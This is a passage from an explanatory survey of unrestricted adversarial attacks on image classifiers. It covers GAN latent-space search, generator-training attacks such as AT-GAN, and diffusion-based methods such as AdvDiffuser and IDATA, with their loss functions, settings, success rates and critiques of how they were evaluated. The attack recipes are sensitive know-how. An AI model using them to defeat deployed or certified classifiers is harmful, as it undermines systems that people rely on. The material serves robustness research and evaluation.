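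GAN training may not converge. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the usual conditions for convergence don't hold when the generator and discriminator are both neural networks. In one well-known failure, the generator produces nearly the same image for every latent vector. Song and colleagues used a steadier training method from *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017). In this method, the discriminator gives an unbounded score instead of a probability, and a penalty keeps the slope of that score close to 1.

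An ordinary GAN gives the user no control over what the image shows. Odena, Olah and Shlens (2016), in *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs*, solved this with the AC-GAN. Its generator takes a class $c$ as well as a latent vector, and its discriminator also has to name the class of each image. This extra output is the auxiliary classifier. Training uses two scores:

$$L_S = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln P(\text{real} \mid x_{\text{real}})\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\ln P(\text{fake} \mid x_{\text{fake}})\big]$$

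$$L_C = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln P(c \mid x_{\text{real}})\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\ln P(c \mid x_{\text{fake}})\big]$$

The discriminator maximises $L_S + L_C$ and the generator maximises $L_C - L_S$. Their objectives therefore conflict over whether an image looks real, but both reward a recognisable class. The latent vector becomes independent of the class. For digits, it might control slant and stroke width, so the same vector gives a thin, slanted 3 or a thin, slanted 7, depending on the class requested.

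AC-GANs of this period generated simple images much better than complex ones. Odena and colleagues trained 100 AC-GANs, each on ten ImageNet classes, and a standard classifier recognised the intended class in 10.1% of the generated images, compared with about 81% of real photographs at the same resolution. *Twin Auxiliary Classifiers GAN* (2019) reports that AC-GANs also produce too few images near the boundary between classes and too little variety within each class. An attack that searches an AC-GAN will therefore tend to miss unusual images, which are probably the hardest to classify.

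### Three terms to minimise

The attacker picks the class the image should show, $s$, and the wrong class the classifier should answer, $t$. The attacker also draws a random latent vector $z^0$ with $m$ numbers, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Starting at $z = z^0$, gradient descent then changes $z$ to lower the loss

$$L = L_0 + \lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2$$

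Throughout the search, the weights of the generator and both classifiers stay fixed, and so does the requested class $s$.

The term $L_0$ is small when the target classifier is confident in the wrong class. If $f(t \mid x)$ is the probability it gives class $t$ for image $x$, then

$$L_0 = -\ln f\big(t \mid G(z, s)\big)$$

The term $L_1$ keeps the latent vector near its starting point. It is zero as long as no number has moved by more than a limit $\epsilon_z$ (the paper writes plain $\epsilon$):

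$$L_1 = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\big(|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon_z,\; 0\big)$$

Its purpose is variety. Without it, searches from different starting points could all end at the same misclassified image.

The term $L_2$ keeps the auxiliary classifier $a$ confident that the image still shows the intended class:

$$L_2 = -\ln a\big(s \mid G(z, s)\big)$$

Without this term, the easiest way to change the classifier's answer from 3 to 8 might be to draw an 8. Song and colleagues hypothesise, but don't test, that the two classifiers make largely unrelated mistakes, so that an image could fool one and not the other. *AT-GAN* (2019) points out that a correct answer from the auxiliary classifier doesn't guarantee that an image looks realistic to people. In the published settings, Song and colleagues set $\lambda_2$ to zero for every MNIST attack, so only the generator's training and the limit on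 movement kept those digits recognisable.

For an untargeted attack, $L_0$ uses whichever wrong class currently has the highest probability.

### One image through the loop

A made-up example with a latent vector of two numbers shows how the terms interact. The generator draws a 3, and the attacker wants the target classifier to answer 8. Suppose both classifiers consider only these two digits. The target classifier's logit for 8 minus its logit for 3 is $-1 + 4z_1 - 2z_2$. The auxiliary classifier's logit for 3 minus its logit for 8 is $3 - 2z_1$. Let $\epsilon_z = 0.1$, $\lambda_1 = 2$ and $\lambda_2 = 1$, and let each step move the vector by 0.04 times the gradient.

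| Step | Latent vector | Target: 8 | Auxiliary: 3 | $L_0$ | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.200, 0.200) | 35% | 93% | 1.04 | 0 | 0.07 | 1.11 |
| 1 | (0.298, 0.148) | 47% | 92% | 0.75 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 2 | (0.375, 0.106) | 57% | 90% | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| 3 | (0.396, 0.072) | 61% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.73 |

At the start, the target classifier correctly classifies the image as a 3. The gradient of $L_0$ raises $z_1$ and lowers $z_2$. Raising $z_1$ also slightly lowers the probability that the auxiliary classifier assigns to 3, so $L_2$ counteracts the increase, but only weakly because that probability is still high. After step 2, the target classifier classifies the image as an 8. By then $z_1$ has moved by 0.175, past the limit, so $L_1$ begins to counteract further movement. On step 3, $z_1$ moves by only 0.02, compared with 0.10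 on step 1.

The real attack ran for 100 to 500 steps and checked the classifier's prediction only after the last one. If the prediction wasn't the one the attacker wanted, the attacker discarded the vector and started again from a new $z^0$, repeating this until an image fooled the classifier. A person then had to decide whether the image was still a 3.

### The two epsilons

Song and colleagues also tested a version that adds a small amount of noise to the generated image:

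$$x = G(z, s) + \epsilon_{\text{attack}} \tanh(\tau)$$

$\tau$ has one entry per pixel value, and the search adjusts it together with $z$. The tanh function squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so no pixel value can change by more than $\epsilon_{\text{attack}}$. For example, if $\epsilon_{\text{attack}} = 0.3$, an entry of 0.5 in $\tau$ changes its pixel value by 0.14. This limit is an ordinary $l_\infty$ budget, except that the unaltered image comes from a generator.

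The latent limit $\epsilon_z$ is measured in standard deviations of the random numbers and doesn't correspond to any fixed change in the pixels. A movement of 0.1 might barely alter the image in one part of the latent space and redraw a stroke in another. The limit also restricts distance from a random starting point rather than from a real image. Since the attacker can draw as many starting points as needed, even a tiny $\epsilon_z$ rules out almost none of the images the generator can make.

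The limit is also soft, because exceeding it only adds to the loss. For each latent number beyond the limit, the penalty's gradient has a constant size of $\lambda_1/m$, so the number will keep moving outward if the other terms push it outward with a larger gradient. The penalty's effect also depends on the step size. In the attack on Mądry's MNIST network, $\lambda_1$ was 50 and the step size was 1. With 100 latent numbers, the penalty would push a number back by 0.5 in one step, five times the limit of 0.1, so the number could overshoot to the other side.

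| Attack | $\epsilon_z$ | $\epsilon_{\text{attack}}$, if noise added | $\lambda_1$ | $\lambda_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, certified defences | 0.1 | – | 100 | 0 |
| MNIST, Mądry's network | 0.1 | 0.3 | 50 | 0 |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 0.03 | 100 | 100 |
| CelebA, woman classified as man | 0.001 | 0.03 | 100 | 100 |
| CelebA, man classified as woman | 0.1 | 0.03 | 100 | 100 |

The two CelebA attacks used the same classifier and generator, yet their latent limits differ by a factor of 100. Song and colleagues evidently treated $\epsilon_z$ as a setting to tune. Plotting robust accuracy against it, as one does with a pixel budget, would make no sense.

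Other researchers have given latent distance a firmer meaning. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) converts real images into latent vectors and measures how far each must move before the classifier fails, using the $l_2$ norm because it fits a natural model of noise in the latent space. In *ATLAS-AL*, Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry (2026) set a hard limit on how far each latent coordinate may be from the average of all latent vectors. This restricts how unusual the vector may be, whereas $\epsilon_z$ restricts how far it may move from its starting point.

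### PGD as a special case

An attack much like PGD comes out of the same formula if a lookup table replaces the GAN. Let $z$ be a whole number and let $G(z, s)$ return the test image with that number among those of class $s$. Then let $\lambda_1$ grow without limit, so that $z$ can't leave its random starting value, and set $\lambda_2$ to zero. The attacker is left with one randomly chosen test image $x_0$ and the noise:

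$$\min_{\tau} \; -\ln f\big(t \mid x_0 + \epsilon_{\text{attack}} \tanh(\tau)\big)$$

This is a targeted attack on cross-entropy loss within an $l_\infty$ budget. Unlike PGD, it uses tanh instead of a projection to stay inside the budget, and it scales the gradient to a fixed length instead of taking its sign.

### Why errors should exist in the latent space

Song and colleagues extend the linear explanation of adversarial examples from pixels to latent vectors, where many small changes can also add up to a large change in the classifier's score.

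This explains why the classifier's answer can change, but the change might be correct if the picture has changed as well. To argue that the classifier is the likelier one to be wrong, Song and colleagues consider a random matrix $W$ that turns $m$ inputs into $n$ outputs, with independent entries no larger than $K$. With probability at least $1 - \gamma$, the average change per output satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n} \max_{\lVert \Delta \rVert_\infty \leq \epsilon} \lVert W\Delta \rVert_1 \;\leq\; \epsilon K m + 4 \epsilon K \sqrt{\frac{m\,(m \ln 2 + \ln(1/\gamma))}{n}}$$

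A generator turns a few numbers into many, and a classifier does the reverse. For a generator that turns 100 latent numbers into the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the bound at 99% probability is about $112\,\epsilon K$. For a classifier that turns those 784 pixels into ten scores, it is about $1{,}613\,\epsilon K$. By this reasoning, a small change to the input should affect the classifier's output more than the generator's.

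The argument is suggestive at best, because it compares two upper bounds that may not be close to the real changes, and trained networks are neither linear nor random. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are strong and that they haven't proved the result for non-linear functions. The evidence that the images kept their class comes from human labellers.

### What counted as success

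Five workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, voted on each image. They could also choose "N/A" if an image didn't look legitimate or didn't belong to any class. On real MNIST digits, 99.6% of the majority votes matched the official labels, so the procedure was reliable for ordinary images. All five workers agreed on a label for roughly half of the adversarial images.

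The search restarted until it fooled the classifier, so every image shown to the workers was already misclassified. The success rate is the share of these images that people assigned to the intended class. It measures how recognisable the images were, not how hard they were to find, so it would be the same even if nine in ten starts had failed.

The tests against certified defences used untargeted attacks on MNIST, with 1,000 images per digit and no added noise. The attacks succeeded 86.6% of the time against a defence by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, and 88.8% of the time against one by Kolter and Wong. The success rate for 8s was above 96% against both defences, but for 1s it was 48.3% and 57.3% respectively. A search for a misclassified 1 therefore often produced an image that people didn't see as a 1 either.

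These defences come with proofs that $l_\infty$ changes of up to 0.1 can cause errors on at most 35.0% of images for the first and 5.8% for the second. Song and colleagues say that their results don't break these guarantees, which cover only small changes to existing images. A generated digit may lie far outside the certified region around every existing image.

The targeted tests used adversarially trained networks and 100 images for each pair of intended and wrong classes. Besides MNIST, they covered SVHN (house numbers from Google Street View) and CelebA (celebrity faces that the classifier had to label female or male). Song and colleagues chose these tasks because workers would find them less ambiguous than CIFAR-10.

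| Network | Accuracy, unaltered images | PGD success | GAN success | GAN success with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (Mądry) | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

Song and colleagues warn that the PGD and GAN columns aren't directly comparable, because the PGD attacks were untargeted and limited to small changes. The numbers therefore don't show that the GAN attack was eight times as strong as PGD on MNIST. Song and colleagues included the PGD rates to show that the networks resisted small changes, and the 10.4% is the best public result against Mądry's network, not a result from their own run. The rates also measure different things. PGD's rate is the share of attacks that fooled the network, whereas the GAN rates are based only on images that had already fooled it.

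On CelebA, the added noise lowered the success rate by 4.4 points, even though extra freedom should make a classifier easier to fool. The rate measures only whether people recognise the image, so it can fall even if the search has become easier.

### Whether people noticed

PGD can also defeat a certified defence if its budget is large enough, so Song and colleagues compared how the two attacks' images looked. They raised the budget of 100-step PGD until it succeeded about as often as the GAN attack. Then they showed people an adversarial image next to a random image from the dataset and asked which was artificial, so guessing would be right half the time.

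| Defence attacked | PGD budget | PGD success | PGD images spotted | GAN images spotted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and others | 0.31 | 86.0% | 92.9% | 76.8% |
| Kolter and Wong | 0.2 | 83.5% | 87.6% | 78.2% |

People found the GAN images harder to spot as fakes, but they still identified more than three quarters of them. An image can be easy to read as a 3 and still look obviously fake. That matters only if the attacker needs the image to pass unnoticed, rather than just be readable.

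MNIST may also exaggerate the difference. A conference reviewer of the paper by Song and colleagues objected that PGD's noise stands out against the plain background of an MNIST digit and might be much less visible in a richer picture, such as one from CIFAR. The same reviewer thought the GAN digits looked distorted too.

### Transfer to other classifiers

Song and colleagues also tested whether the images would fool other models. They took the images made against Mądry's MNIST network, kept those that people had labelled as the intended digit, and ran five other classifiers on them. The table shows each classifier's accuracy.

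| Classifier | Ordinary images | GAN images | GAN images with noise of up to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's design, standard training | 99.5% | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| ResNet, standard training | 99.3% | 92.7% | 73.8% |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 99.4% | 93.7% | 84.9% |
| Raghunathan and others | 95.8% | 77.1% | 78.1% |
| Kolter and Wong | 98.2% | 84.3% | 63.0% |

Song and colleagues call the transfer moderate. Without noise, three of the five classifiers, including an undefended network of the same design as the attacked one, classified more than 92% of the images correctly, so most of the errors were specific to the attacked network. This also supports the human labels, since an image that most other classifiers classify correctly is unlikely to be a badly drawn digit. Adding noise made transfer stronger against four of the five, but 0.3 is a large noise budget, and the test doesn't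 separate the effect of the noise from that of the generated digit.

### Training data and small datasets

Song and colleagues trained the GAN on every part of each dataset, including the test images and, for SVHN, 531,131 extra images. The classifiers were trained only on the training images. Song and colleagues argue that attackers may have access to many images, which is plausible, but this choice gave the generator examples of digits and faces that were not in the classifiers' training data. Errors on recognisable images still count as errors, but the results don't show how far the success rates would fall with a generator trained only on the classifier's own data.

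A reviewer called the comparison with defences built for small changes somewhat misleading and asked for a clearer statement that it wasn't a fair test of those defences. The reviewer also doubted that the method would work on ImageNet, because GANs generated complex images poorly at the time. As a more natural defence, the reviewer suggested training classifiers on the generated images. Three years later, *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021) reported that training on images from this attack lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

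### Later searches

Better generators have since removed some of the limits on image quality. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (2022) searched the latent space of StyleGAN2 without access to the target's gradients. StyleGAN2 produces detailed, realistic images of subjects such as faces. According to *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026), the 2022 attack needs fewer than 20,000 queries, but it can reach only the small part of image space that the GAN covers. It also loses detail when it converts a real image into a latent vector, and a generator trained on faces can't be used to attack other kinds of classifier.

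Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, used an evolutionary algorithm instead of gradients. Their search keeps a population of latent vectors, combines and mutates them, and favours those whose images lower the classifier's confidence in the intended class and bring its top two class probabilities closer together. They fooled the classifier with 35% of 1.5 million generated MNIST images and about 75% of the CIFAR-10 images.

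These rates count all the images produced during the search, so they measure how often the classifier failed, unlike Song and colleagues' rates, which rely on human labels. The paper states that people could classify every image correctly but describes no test with human labellers. Many of the images are probably near-copies of one another, because each new vector is derived from earlier ones.

Part of any such result could come from the classifier's ordinary mistakes on generated images. Gibson and colleagues measured this by comparing random latent vectors with their method, which learns from each query where misclassified images are likely to be. Both had 650 queries for each of 20 pairs of intended and wrong classes. The table gives the average number of images per pair that the classifier put in the chosen wrong class.

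| Classifier | Random vectors | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard training | 1.2 | 174.4 |
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 5.2 | 71.8 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 10.9 | 203.4 |
| ImageNet, standard training | 18.9 | 86.4 |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 15.3 | 115.1 |

Random vectors cause some errors on every classifier, but a guided search finds about 5 to 145 times as many. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network made more errors than the standard one under both methods, although the two networks also differ in design. These counts assume that the generator produced images of the requested class.

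A large set of errors can also suggest what a classifier relies on. When Gibson and colleagues searched for stingray images that an ImageNet classifier would label as great white sharks, every image they found showed open ocean, which suggests that the classifier was responding more to the water than to the animal.

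## Attacks that train the generator, and the move to diffusion models

A search for latent vectors keeps the generator's weights fixed and starts over for every image. In 2019, two research teams instead trained the generator itself, until almost any random latent vector produced an image that the classifier got wrong. This training tends to make the images worse, and the teams dealt with that in different ways.

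### AT-GAN: a copy tied to the original generator

*AT-GAN* describes two training stages. The first trains an ordinary generator $G_0$, of the kind that latent search uses. In the second stage, the attacker freezes $G_0$, makes a copy $G$ and trains only the copy, to lower $L = \alpha L_a + \beta L_d$, where

$$L_a = \mathbb{E}_z\big[-\ln f(t \mid G(z,s))\big], \qquad L_d = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\lVert G_0(z,s) + \rho - G(z,s) \rVert_2\big]$$

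$L_a$ is small when the target classifier $f$ is confident in a wrong class $t$. $L_d$ is the distance between the images the two generators make from the same latent vector $z$ and class $s$, with a little random noise $\rho$ added. On MNIST, the weights were $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. After training, the attacker draws a latent vector and runs $G$ once, without gradients or access to the classifier.

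The paper wrongly argues that if $L_d$ is small enough, the misleading images have almost the same distribution as real ones. That can't be true of a successful attack, because a classifier would then be about equally accurate on both kinds of image. One of the MNIST classifiers gets 99.1% of real digits right but only 1.3% of AT-GAN's. The proof wrongly assumes that images that lie close together have similar probabilities.

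The attack itself was strong, even against networks adversarially trained with iterative attacks such as PGD. The table gives the range of success rates over the networks tested:

| Dataset | PGD | Latent search | AT-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, four networks | 5.9–81.1% | 44.5–87.8% | 90.0–99.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, four networks | 28.8–34.7% | 80.0–84.6% | 91.6–93.5% |
| CelebA, three networks | 10.5–11.4% | 81.6–90.6% | 97.8–99.6% |

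The paper does not report having people label the images, so an AT-GAN digit that nobody could read would still count as a success. The images also depended on the network they were made for. On a second MNIST network, they succeeded 65.3% of the time when that network had ordinary training and 17.2% when it had PGD-style adversarial training.

### Adaptive generation: keeping the discriminator

Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, object that AT-GAN's distance term stops the generator from moving far from its original images but doesn't guarantee that any image stays within a known distance. They kept the discriminator in the second stage instead, so the ordinary GAN loss trains the generator to produce realistic images of the requested class without requiring each one to resemble a particular image.

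Dunn and colleagues added a second term to this loss, the margin $m$ by which the correct class's score exceeds the highest score of any other class. The generator is trained to push $m$ below zero. Simply summing the two losses failed. When they compared the two gradients during training, they found that in a GAN trained from scratch the gradients came to point in almost opposite directions, so changes that made an image more misleading also made it less realistic.

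Starting from a fully trained GAN reduced the conflict. They also multiplied the losses instead of adding them, after passing each through a function that flattens out once the loss is low enough:

$$L = h(l_{\text{GAN}}) \cdot h(m), \qquad h(v) = \begin{cases} 1 + e^{v} & v \leq 0 \\ 2 + v & v > 0 \end{cases}$$

The second factor is 4 when the correct class leads by 2, and falls to 2 when the lead is cut to zero. But if the correct class is already behind by 2, pushing it to 4 behind lowers the factor only from 1.14 to 1.02, so the generator gains little from making a wrong answer more wrong. The misleading loss still dominated, and the images looked unrealistic. On MNIST, Dunn and colleagues therefore applied the combined loss at a random 10% of training steps and the ordinary GAN loss at the rest.

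Workers then labelled the results. The main target was Kolter and Wong's certified MNIST classifier. Workers saw the intended digit in 80% of the untargeted images that fooled it, compared with 90% for an undefended network. The unmodified GAN also fooled the certified classifier occasionally, but workers saw the intended digit in only 66% of those images, so the extra training raised both the number of errors and the share that were real errors.

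The generated digits were recognisable but usually not convincing. When workers had to choose between a generated digit and a real one, they mistook the generated digit for the real one 24% of the time, compared with 21.8% for latent search.

Dunn and colleagues also took BigGAN, a published generator for ImageNet, and trained it against an ordinary classifier, ResNet-152. Within 40 steps, more than 99% of its images fooled the classifier. Training it to make the classifier give one chosen wrong label was harder, taking around 100 steps before 10% of images succeeded. It also damaged the images, typically lowering their Inception Score, a measure of quality and variety, from 70 to 12 (higher is better). Workers labelled only the MNIST images, so it is unknown how many of the ImageNet images still showed the intended class.

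### Cost and variety

Once trained, these generators are fast. In *AT-GAN*'s timing test, generating 1,000 MNIST images took 0.2 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for PGD and at least two and a half minutes for latent search. Dunn and colleagues estimate that their generator is 400 to 2,000 times faster than latent search, because it needs one pass, while latent search needs 100 to 500 steps of four passes each.

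Both comparisons leave out the generator's training. Dunn and colleagues trained for 45,000 steps on batches of 100, generating 4.5 million images. A latent search could make between 9,000 and 45,000 adversarial examples with the same number of generator runs. This rough count ignores the discriminator's updates and failed searches. An evaluator who wants a thousand images to test one classifier may be better off searching, while someone who wants millions for adversarial training would do better to train the generator.

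It is less clear which method finds the greater variety of errors. *AT-GAN* includes plots in which its images separate into ten clusters much as real ones do. This shows that the classes stay distinct, but not that the images within a class differ. A trained generator can also miss some kinds of error. Dunn and colleagues trained a separate generator for each target label, and in 100 seconds the one for "1" produced no 0 that the classifier labeled as a 1.

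In their adversarial training experiment, they trained a fresh copy of the GAN against the classifier in each round, added 80,000 of its images to the classifier's training data and continued training until the classifier got almost everything right. Each new generator still found new errors. Its fooling rate was over 80% in the early rounds, and the pattern was the same 30 rounds later. So any single generator finds only some of the classifier's errors, and retraining it finds others. The same defence quickly stopped latent search, which uses a fixed generator. The human checks didn't cover this experiment, so some of the later "errors" may have been images that no longer showed the intended digit.

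AdvGAN, which Chaowei Xiao and others introduced in 2018, also trains a generator against a classifier, but its generator takes an existing image and produces a small change to add to it. The result is a restricted adversarial example, and AdvGAN is in effect a fast substitute for PGD. Dunn and colleagues stress that when a defence is proven to withstand all changes within $\epsilon$, a generator of such changes must fail, but a generator of whole images may still succeed.

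### Why diffusion models replaced GANs

The main problem with GANs was the images they produced. Chen, Gao and colleagues argued in *AdvDiffuser* (2023) that moving a latent vector changes an image's high-level content in ways that people notice, and often leaves the image distorted or ambiguous. They added that training the generator tends to give limited success rates. BigGAN's loss of quality shows that this training also makes images less realistic. Diffusion models produce better and more varied images, and an attacker can use a downloaded one without further training.

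To make a picture, a diffusion model starts from pure noise $x_T$. At each step, a network estimates the noise $\hat{n}$ in the current image, and the sampler removes part of it and adds back a smaller amount of fresh noise:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} \Big( x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}} \, \hat{n}(x_t, t, y) \Big) + \sigma_t \, n$$

Here $\alpha_t$ sets the amount of noise for step $t$, $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is the product of these values up to step $t$, $n$ is random noise and $\sigma_t$ is its size. Early steps determine the layout of the image, and later ones fill in detail. The class or text prompt $y$ guides what appears in the image.

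AdvDiffuser adds a short PGD attack after each of these steps. The attack moves the partly denoised image in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, within an $l_2$ limit smaller than the noise the diffusion model uses at that point. The next denoising step then smooths away whatever looks unnatural but leaves some of the adversarial effect. AdvDiffuser used 100 denoising steps with one PGD step each on CIFAR-10, and 400 with up to 25 each on ImageNet, so a single ImageNet image could need 10,000 gradients.

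AdvDiffuser can start from noise alone or from a photograph. With a photograph, it first identifies the regions that contribute most to the classifier's prediction and keeps them close to the original, so most of the change falls elsewhere. This should protect the object if the classifier relies on it. But if the classifier under attack recognises sharks by the water around them, AdvDiffuser would protect the water and alter the shark.

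Chen and colleagues tested it on the adversarially trained CelebA classifier that Song and colleagues had attacked:

| Measure | Latent search in a GAN | AdvDiffuser |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 91.1% | 99.1% |
| Seconds per image | 23.6 | 12.8 |
| FID | 15.6 | 8.4 |

FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones using features from a neural network, and a lower score is better. The success rates probably don't measure the same thing. Song and colleagues' 91.1% is the share of already misclassified faces that people recognised, while AdvDiffuser's 99.1% appears to be the share of images that fooled the classifier. The FID and time figures are better evidence for the move to diffusion models.

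AdvDiffuser also did well against adversarially trained models from RobustBench, this time starting from photographs:

| Models | Robust accuracy, restricted attacks | Accuracy under AdvDiffuser |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, three models | 80.4–82.3% ($l_2$, 0.5) | 9.8–11.8% |
| ImageNet, three models | 29.2–38.1% ($l_\infty$, 4/255) | 0.2–0.6% |

The paper labels the CIFAR-10 figures as success rates, but they make sense only as the accuracy remaining after the attack, since the figure for an undefended network is 0.27%. The ImageNet images stayed close to the originals. Their LPIPS, a distance between two images that also relies on a neural network's features, was 0.05, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for the two rival attacks.

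Training on AdvDiffuser's images is a poor defence so far. A CIFAR-10 network trained on images AdvDiffuser made from scratch kept 30.2% accuracy under an attack limited by LPIPS, compared with 0% for a network trained for $l_2$ robustness. But the AdvDiffuser-trained network was only 61.2% accurate on unaltered images, and it did worse than the $l_2$-trained network under $l_\infty$ changes of 8/255.

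### Three ways to aim at the finished image

AdvDiffuser computes its gradient on a half-finished, noisy image, but the attack's success depends on the classifier's output for the finished one. A change that helps early on may have little effect by the end. Attacks from 2025 and 2026 address this by previewing the finished image, computing the exact gradient, or using no gradients.

*Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that starts from a written instruction, such as "Realistic image of boat, specifically, canoe", and needs no photograph. At each step, the attack makes a rough preview of the final picture in up to four large denoising jumps. It runs a classifier on the preview and uses the gradient to adjust the current noisy image. The sampler also makes an ordinary picture from the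 same starting noise, and the attack must stay within a set $l_2$ distance of that picture's denoising path. The instruction has less influence near the edges of the picture, which leaves more room for misleading backgrounds.

In one test with a vision transformer as the substitute model, using the previews with four jumps raised success across the target classifiers from 43.3% to 60.1%.

Computing the exact gradient takes a great deal of memory, as it did in tests of purification defences. In August 2026, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, avoided this with a process that can run backwards. It carries two copies of the image, $u$ and $v$, and updates them in turn:

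$$u' = a u + b\, \hat{n}(v), \qquad v' = a v + b\, \hat{n}(u')$$

The noise network $\hat{n}$ cannot be inverted, but $u$ and $v$ can still be recovered from $u'$ and $v'$. The second equation gives $v$, and the first then gives $u$. The software can therefore recompute earlier states during the gradient computation instead of storing them, which reduced peak memory from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes.

IDATA begins with a photograph, adds noise up to step 20 of 50, and searches for a change to the noisy image that will fool a substitute classifier after denoising. It alters only the image's coarse structure. Pan and colleagues present this restriction as a way to make the images mislead more classifiers, but in their own component test it lowered the average success rate from 67.3% to 65.0%. It did improve LPIPS, from 0.159 to 0.138.

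In November 2026, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, dropped the gradient. Their attacker sees only the target's class probabilities. At each of the last five denoising steps, and once before them, the attack tries random directions $r_k$ and records how each affects $S$, the log-probability of the strongest wrong class:

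$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{q} \sum_{k=1}^{q} \frac{S(x + \eta r_k) - S(x)}{\eta} \, r_k$$

Directions that raise $S$ get a positive weight and directions that lower it get a negative one, so the weighted sum approximates the gradient. The attack takes a step along the sign of this estimate, and denoising continues. Each estimate uses 120 queries, and an image needs at most 720. Versions based on other query attacks also worked, including Square Attack, though that version left accuracy twice as high.

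The attacker can also steer the denoiser towards whichever class the target model currently ranks second. This cut average accuracy from 12.1% to 6.1%, but FID worsened from 59.6 to 67.4 because features of the second class can appear in the image. A milder option is to search for a small change to the prompt. For the strongest version of the attack, this was less effective than using a similar number of queries on the image.

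### Results on ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers

All three attacks used ImageNet classes, and the table gives their main results. For the query attack, it shows the version without extra steering.

| Attack | Ordinary classifiers | Image quality | Adversarially trained classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Six: 62.0–75.8% success | LPIPS 0.03–0.04 | – |
| IDATA | Eleven: 43.0–65.0% success | FID 59.8–64.3 | Four: 62.8% success |
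| Probability queries | Eleven: accuracy falls from 89.4% to 12.1% | FID 59.6 | Four: accuracy falls from 83.2% to 9.6% |

The ranges cover different substitute models. The main tests by Hu and colleagues included no adversarially trained classifier. They added a stricter test in which an error counts only if the predicted label falls outside the true label's broader category, so calling a great white shark a tiger shark does not count. Success rates then fell to between 47.9% and 57.4%. They also made what they describe as the first misleading 3D objects generated without a reference. These lowered a classifier's accuracy to 2.8%, though its accuracy on ordinary generated objects was already only 21.5%.

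Pan and colleagues appear to count images that the classifiers already got wrong, since their table lists an average success rate of 10.6% for unaltered photographs. IDATA beat the best rival by only 0.8 to 1.8 points, depending on the substitute model. The query attack had a clearer lead over attacks that rely on a substitute, the best of which left 17.7% accuracy, but unlike them it could query the target up to 720 times per image.

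Both 2026 papers used the same four adversarially trained classifiers, which had an error rate of 16.8% before any attack. Using the same substitute model throughout, IDATA raised the error rate by 46 points on these networks and by about 47 points on ordinary classifiers, so adversarial training made almost no difference. But three of the four networks had trained on adversarial examples taken from other models, unlike the networks that Mądry's team trained with PGD. AdvDiffuser's RobustBench results are better evidence for networks trained on strong attacks against themselves, and those results came from an attacker with full access to the model.

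Chen and colleagues also ran a version of the attack that uses only the target's final label. More queries made this version weaker, and the target's accuracy rose from 37.9% with 360 queries to 45.2% with 7,200. The extra queries moved each image closer to the original, right up to the decision boundary, and many images returned to the correct class when saved as eight-bit files.

The image-quality figures are harder to compare than the success rates. Unaltered photographs have an FID of 57.8 in the tests of both 2026 attacks, so a score of 59.6 is nearly as good as possible. AdvDiffuser's ImageNet scores of about 26 come from a different comparison, so they don't mean that its pictures were better. Hu and colleagues avoided FID as a main measure partly because the network used to compute it might also be fooled. LPIPS relies on a network too, and IDATA's loss includes LPIPS, so a low value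 shows that the optimisation worked but is weaker evidence of how the pictures look to people.

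## Checking labels and comparing scores when there is no fixed budget

With a small epsilon, an evaluator can reuse the label of the original image. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) explains that this is not possible when an attacker may submit any image. The nearest labelled image may be too far away to help. Dunn and colleagues picked ten of their generated digits that resembled the training set and looked for the closest training image. It was 0.838 away in $l_\infty$, compared with the 0.1 that certified MNIST classifiers typically withstand. If a classifier's answer for such a digit differs from the intended label, the classifier may have misclassified it or the generator may have produced a different digit, and the evaluator has to find out which.

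Researchers also differ on which images count as unrestricted adversarial examples. Dunn and colleagues say that Song's team defined them as realistic images, but their own definition includes any image with a recognisable class. A crude 3 that nobody would take for real handwriting counts only under this wider definition.

### People, classifiers and similarity scores

The most direct way to check a label is to have people vote on it, but the result depends on the voting rule. Suppose each of five people independently has an 80% chance of naming the intended class. A majority will name it 94% of the time, but all five will do so only 33% of the time. Song and colleagues used a majority vote and Brown and colleagues required unanimity, so the same images could pass the first test and mostly fail the second.

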